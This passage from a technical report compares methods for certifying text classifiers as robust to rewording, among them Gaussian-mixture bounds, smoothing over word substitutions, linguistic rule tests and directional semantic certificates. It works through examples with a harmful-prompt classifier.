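A lower threshold is stricter because the classifier flags more prompts. It raises BERT's result from 55% to 100%, but the classifier then flags 59 of the 100 benign prompts instead of 6. The rise is so large because BERT's mixture has a single component, and its two results imply a curve centred at a score of 0.48 to 0.50. The higher threshold is near the middle of this curve, while the lower one is far out in its tail.

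### Why the guarantee is not about real text

The calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but real prompts may not follow that distribution. BERT flagged 86% of the harmful test prompts, compared with a certified 55%, and Llama flagged all 100, compared with a certified 80%. Chance can't explain such large differences in a sample of 100. Either the real scores don't follow the fitted curves or the test prompts differ from the 10,000 prompts used to fit the mixture.

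Llama's mixture also leaves out correlations between coordinates. A full covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from 10,000 prompts, so the researchers kept only the variances. Leaving out the correlations can make the curve of scores too narrow or too wide. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Their sum has a variance of 3.8 and their difference a variance of 0.2, but without the correlation the formula gives 2 for both.

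A developer could avoid the bell curves by counting how many of the 10,000 harmful prompts score above the threshold. If those prompts are a random sample, the count gives the probability to within about one percentage point. The mixture can also estimate how often rarer, lower scores occur, but that estimate depends most on the assumed shape of the curve.

BERT's 100% is a rounded figure. The classifier does not catch every harmful prompt, since one of the known prompts scored below even the strict threshold. A certified probability also offers little protection against an attacker, who can keep trying prompts until one gets through.

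### Proofs over lists of sentences

The embedding gap matters much less if the set consists of sentences from the start. For a set $T$ of rewordings of $s$, the claim to prove is

$$N(E(s'))=N(E(s))\quad\text{for every } s'\in T.$$

Every member of this set is a sentence, so a person can read any counterexample. The claim also covers the encoder, which proofs over boxes leave out.

The simplest choice of $T$ is a list of rewordings. Koomullil certifies that no rewording on a declared list moves the embedding by more than a stated distance, which a user can compare with the margin of the decision. In one of Koomullil's examples, a synonym moves the embedding by 0.35 while the margin is 0.10, so the decision may change. This is a particular concern for short questions, because in Koomullil's pilots their listed rewordings often lay farther from the original than a question with a different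 meaning did.

The certificate includes an explicit assumption, called the "paraphrase oracle", that the listed sentences really are rewordings, so a reader can reject it. The result does not cover a sentence missing from the list, even one that differs from a listed sentence by a single letter.

A table of synonyms defines a much larger set of sentences, far too many to run one by one. In their overview of the field, Casadio and colleagues describe methods that instead bound the vectors of each word's options and pass the bounds through the network. One pass covers every combination, but the bounds for each word also include empty space, meaning vectors that belong to none of its options. The networks were also small, with around 100,000 weights. ARC, a tool for networks that read text word by word, saves computation by storing the network's internal state for altered sentences that start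 the same way.

### Voting over altered sentences

Randomised smoothing can handle much larger models because it uses only their outputs. It builds a new classifier that alters the input at random many times, runs the original model on each version and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this voting classifier, not to the original model.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to certify language models against word substitutions. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and CluCERT keeps only the most important ones. It then randomly keeps $s$ of the $n$ remaining words and replaces the others with words of similar meaning. It makes 1,000 such versions, groups them by their embeddings and keeps only the largest group. The language model then labels the versions in that group.

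The set for the proof contains every text that differs from the shortened input in at most $d$ words. A changed word can affect the vote only through versions that keep it. The share of versions that keep at least one of $d$ changed words is

$$\Delta_d=1-\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

Let $p$ be the share of versions that get the winning label. With two possible labels, the winner stays the same if

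$$p-\gamma\Delta_d>0.5,$$

where $\gamma$ limits how often a changed word that survives in a version also changes the label. Setting $\gamma=1$ is always safe. Because $p$ comes from a random sample, the method uses a cautious estimate of it, and the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

Suppose the method keeps two of ten words. One changed word then affects 20% of the versions, two affect 37.8% and three affect 53.3%. If $p=0.95$ and $\gamma=1$, the certificate covers two changed words but not three. If the method kept eight of the ten words, a single change would affect 80% of the versions, and no certificate would be possible even at $p=1$. Certifying more changes therefore means keeping fewer words, which makes a proof less likely because the model must still get the label right after the method has replaced most of the sentence.

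Wang and colleagues report the average number of word changes that they could certify with ChatGPT-3.5:

| Task | Average certified changes |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 1.58 words |
| Topic of news articles | 3.51 words |
| Math word problems | 1.16 words |

These figures depend on several assumptions. Wang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to about $p$, which is valid if the model's answer is independent of whether a version keeps a changed word. In the ten-word example with $p=0.85$, this choice certifies two changed words, while the safe value of 1 certifies only one.

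The proof also requires replacements to depend only on the remaining words, so that inputs that differ only in removed words produce the same version. But the method looks for words similar to the removed ones, so "good" and "bad" would usually have different replacements. The proof does not show that the same limit on the vote holds after clustering, either. The reported numbers are therefore better read as estimates than as strict guarantees.

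The counts also refer to the shortened text. Changing one word of the original could make the language model keep different words, so one edit by a user may count as several.

The number of changed words is a poor measure of meaning, even if the proof is flawless. "Aren't you a chatbot?" is two substitutions away from "Are you a robot?", but "Are you a chump?" is only one away, so a certificate that allows two changes to cover the first sentence would also cover the second, which asks something else. In a math problem, replacing "three" with "five" usually changes the correct answer, so a certificate that covers this change would guarantee a mistake, but news topics are less sensitive to single words. A certificate can't cover the paraphrase "Is there a person typing these replies?" however many substitutions it allows, because substitution can't change the number of words.

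### Linguistic rules in place of distance

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that researchers took the wrong idea of robustness from image recognition. They criticize "local continuous robustness", the requirement that a model give the same answer throughout a ball in the embedding space. Suppose a classifier labels "the movie was good" correctly and still does so when "film", "flick" or "cinema" replaces "movie". Some nearby vectors that correspond to no word may still get the wrong label. A verifier then can't prove the classifier robust in any ball that includes those vectors, although no user could trigger the error.

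They also argue that such balls cover few of the ways people rephrase a sentence. A model that is robust around "the movie was good" may handle "the film was nice" but still fail on "an enjoyable thriller". Word embeddings also often place "good" and "bad" close together, so a ball can include a word that reverses the correct label.

The objection about rephrasing is weaker for sentence encoders. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska discuss word embeddings, where a ball lets each word's vector move but keeps the number of words fixed. A sentence encoder turns a text of any length into one vector, so a region can contain both "the movie was good" and "an enjoyable thriller". The objections about empty space and opposite meanings still apply.

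As an alternative, they propose testing models on linguistic rules. A rule generates a set $S'$ of sentences that show some feature of language, such as negation, together with their correct labels. One of their templates produces sentences like "This horror movie is not very boring", which count as positive. The model passes if its average performance $p'$ on these sentences is at most a small tolerance $\tau$ below its usual performance $p$:

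$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\in S'}[p']\ge p-\tau.$$

The correct label may differ from the original sentence's label, so the test can check whether the model reacts to a negation. A region with a single label can't represent such a change. But an average allows exceptions. If a model's usual accuracy is 90% and the test's tolerance is five points, the model passes even if it gets 15% of the rule's sentences wrong.

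To see whether robustness in small regions helps with such rules, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained small sentiment classifiers with interval bounds at two values of ε. These are some of the accuracies on their template sentences:

| Network and rule | Ordinary training | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, negation | 40% | 39% | 42% |
| Convolutional, negation | 38% | 50% | 47% |
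| Fully connected, mixed sentiment | 47% | 29% | 28% |

They conclude that the robust models do no better than ordinary ones and sometimes do worse. The exception is the convolutional network, which showed a statistically significant improvement on negation, but only to the level of guessing. A BERT model without robust training reached 79% on negation. The regions were very small. The larger ε is about 0.3% of the width of the embedding space, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger regions such as rewording boxes.

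Casadio and colleagues argue for geometric regions. An accuracy test checks a finite number of points, whereas each verified region contains infinitely many. Few of those points correspond to sentences, but the certificate covers any sentence that falls inside the region, even one that no rule would have generated. A linguistic test doesn't provide this worst-case guarantee.

Developers can combine the two approaches. Casadio and colleagues already use rules for negation and verb tense to build boxes. A developer can also turn a small rule into a proof by testing every sentence it generates. A template with three slots and 20 options for each produces 8,000 sentences, few enough to run through the whole system. If the classifier gets them all right, the proof covers exactly the sentences that template can produce.

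### Moving along a direction of meaning

A certificate can cover one chosen change instead of movement in every direction. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classifiers that embed pictures and text in the same space. Such a classifier labels a picture by finding the closest label text, for example "a photo of a gyoza".

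To study what happens as a gyoza, a kind of dumpling, becomes more triangular, the researchers embed "A photo of gyoza" and "A photo of triangular gyoza". These two vectors span a plane. The picture's embedding has a part of length $r$ in this plane and a part $z_\perp$ perpendicular to it. The method rotates the first part and leaves the second unchanged:

$$z(\varphi)=r(\cos\varphi\,e_1+\sin\varphi\,e_2)+z_\perp.$$

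Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular directions in the plane, and the angle $\varphi$ measures the extent of the change. The path ends at the angle of the target text or a reference picture.

Along this path, the margin between any two labels has the form

$$m(\varphi)=A\cos\varphi+B\sin\varphi+C.$$

Solving $m(\varphi)=0$ for every pair of labels gives all the angles at which the label can change. In the dumpling example, the label stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the path and then becomes "samosa".

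With $A=0.3$, $B=-0.4$ and $C=0.1$, the margin starts at 0.4 and reaches zero at 48.4°. If the path ends at 60°, the certificate holds for about 81% of it. This calculation is exact and needs no separate verifier, but the path is a curve with no volume, so a real picture of a more triangular gyoza would almost certainly have an embedding slightly off the curve.

To allow for this, Yang and colleagues add a misalignment budget $\delta$. The label holds for every embedding within $\delta$ of the path as long as the margin exceeds $\delta$ times the distance between the two label embeddings. If $\delta=0.1$ and that distance is 1, the certified part of the example shrinks from 48.4° to 36.9°. The budget turns the path into a narrow tube, so the developer again has to choose the size of a region. The researchers test several budgets but don't estimate how far the embeddings of real pictures are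 from the path.

They also compare their paths with paths fitted to sequences of real pictures, measuring how much of each path keeps the original label. The text-based paths usually match the fitted paths better than ExactLine does, an older method that follows a straight line between two pictures. But for aircraft backgrounds, the average difference was 14.9 percentage points with the text-based paths and 13.0 with ExactLine.

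The mathematics also applies to sentences if the encoder produces vectors of length one and the classifier compares them with label embeddings. For the robot-question classifier, a developer could instead follow a straight line between the embeddings of two rewordings and compute where the label changes.

The interpretation carries over less well to sentences. Dumplings can become gradually more triangular, but the points between a casual question and a formal one usually don't correspond to any sentence. Rewording also tends to change several things at once, and Yang and colleagues warn that prompts differing in more than the intended attribute bring other factors into the plane. A change in wording could easily outweigh the intended change in meaning, as it did in Frias's comparisons.

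The budget might also have to be large. The paraphrase of Cao's polar bear headline was 0.49 from the original. If paraphrases were a similar distance from the path, the example's starting margin of 0.4 would be too small to certify anything. A directional certificate may still help a developer check one specified change, such as increasing formality, but it does not cover rewording in general.

### The alternatives compared

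| Method | What it proves | Over what set | Main assumption | Does it include an unseen rewording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | The probability of a score above the threshold | A fitted distribution of embeddings | Real embeddings follow that distribution | Only on average |
| List of rewordings | The same label for every sentence | The listed sentences | The rewordings keep their label | No |
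| Smoothing over word changes | The voting classifier keeps its label, with 95% confidence | Shortened texts with at most $d$ changed words | The limit on changes in the vote is valid | Yes, within the budget |
| Linguistic rule | Nothing beyond average accuracy, unless the developer tests every sentence | Sentences that the rule generates | The rule assigns correct labels | Only if the rule generates it and the developer tests it |
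| Direction of meaning | The same label up to a stated extent | A path, or a tube of radius $\delta$ around it | The real change stays within $\delta$ of the path | Only if its embedding lies in the certified part |
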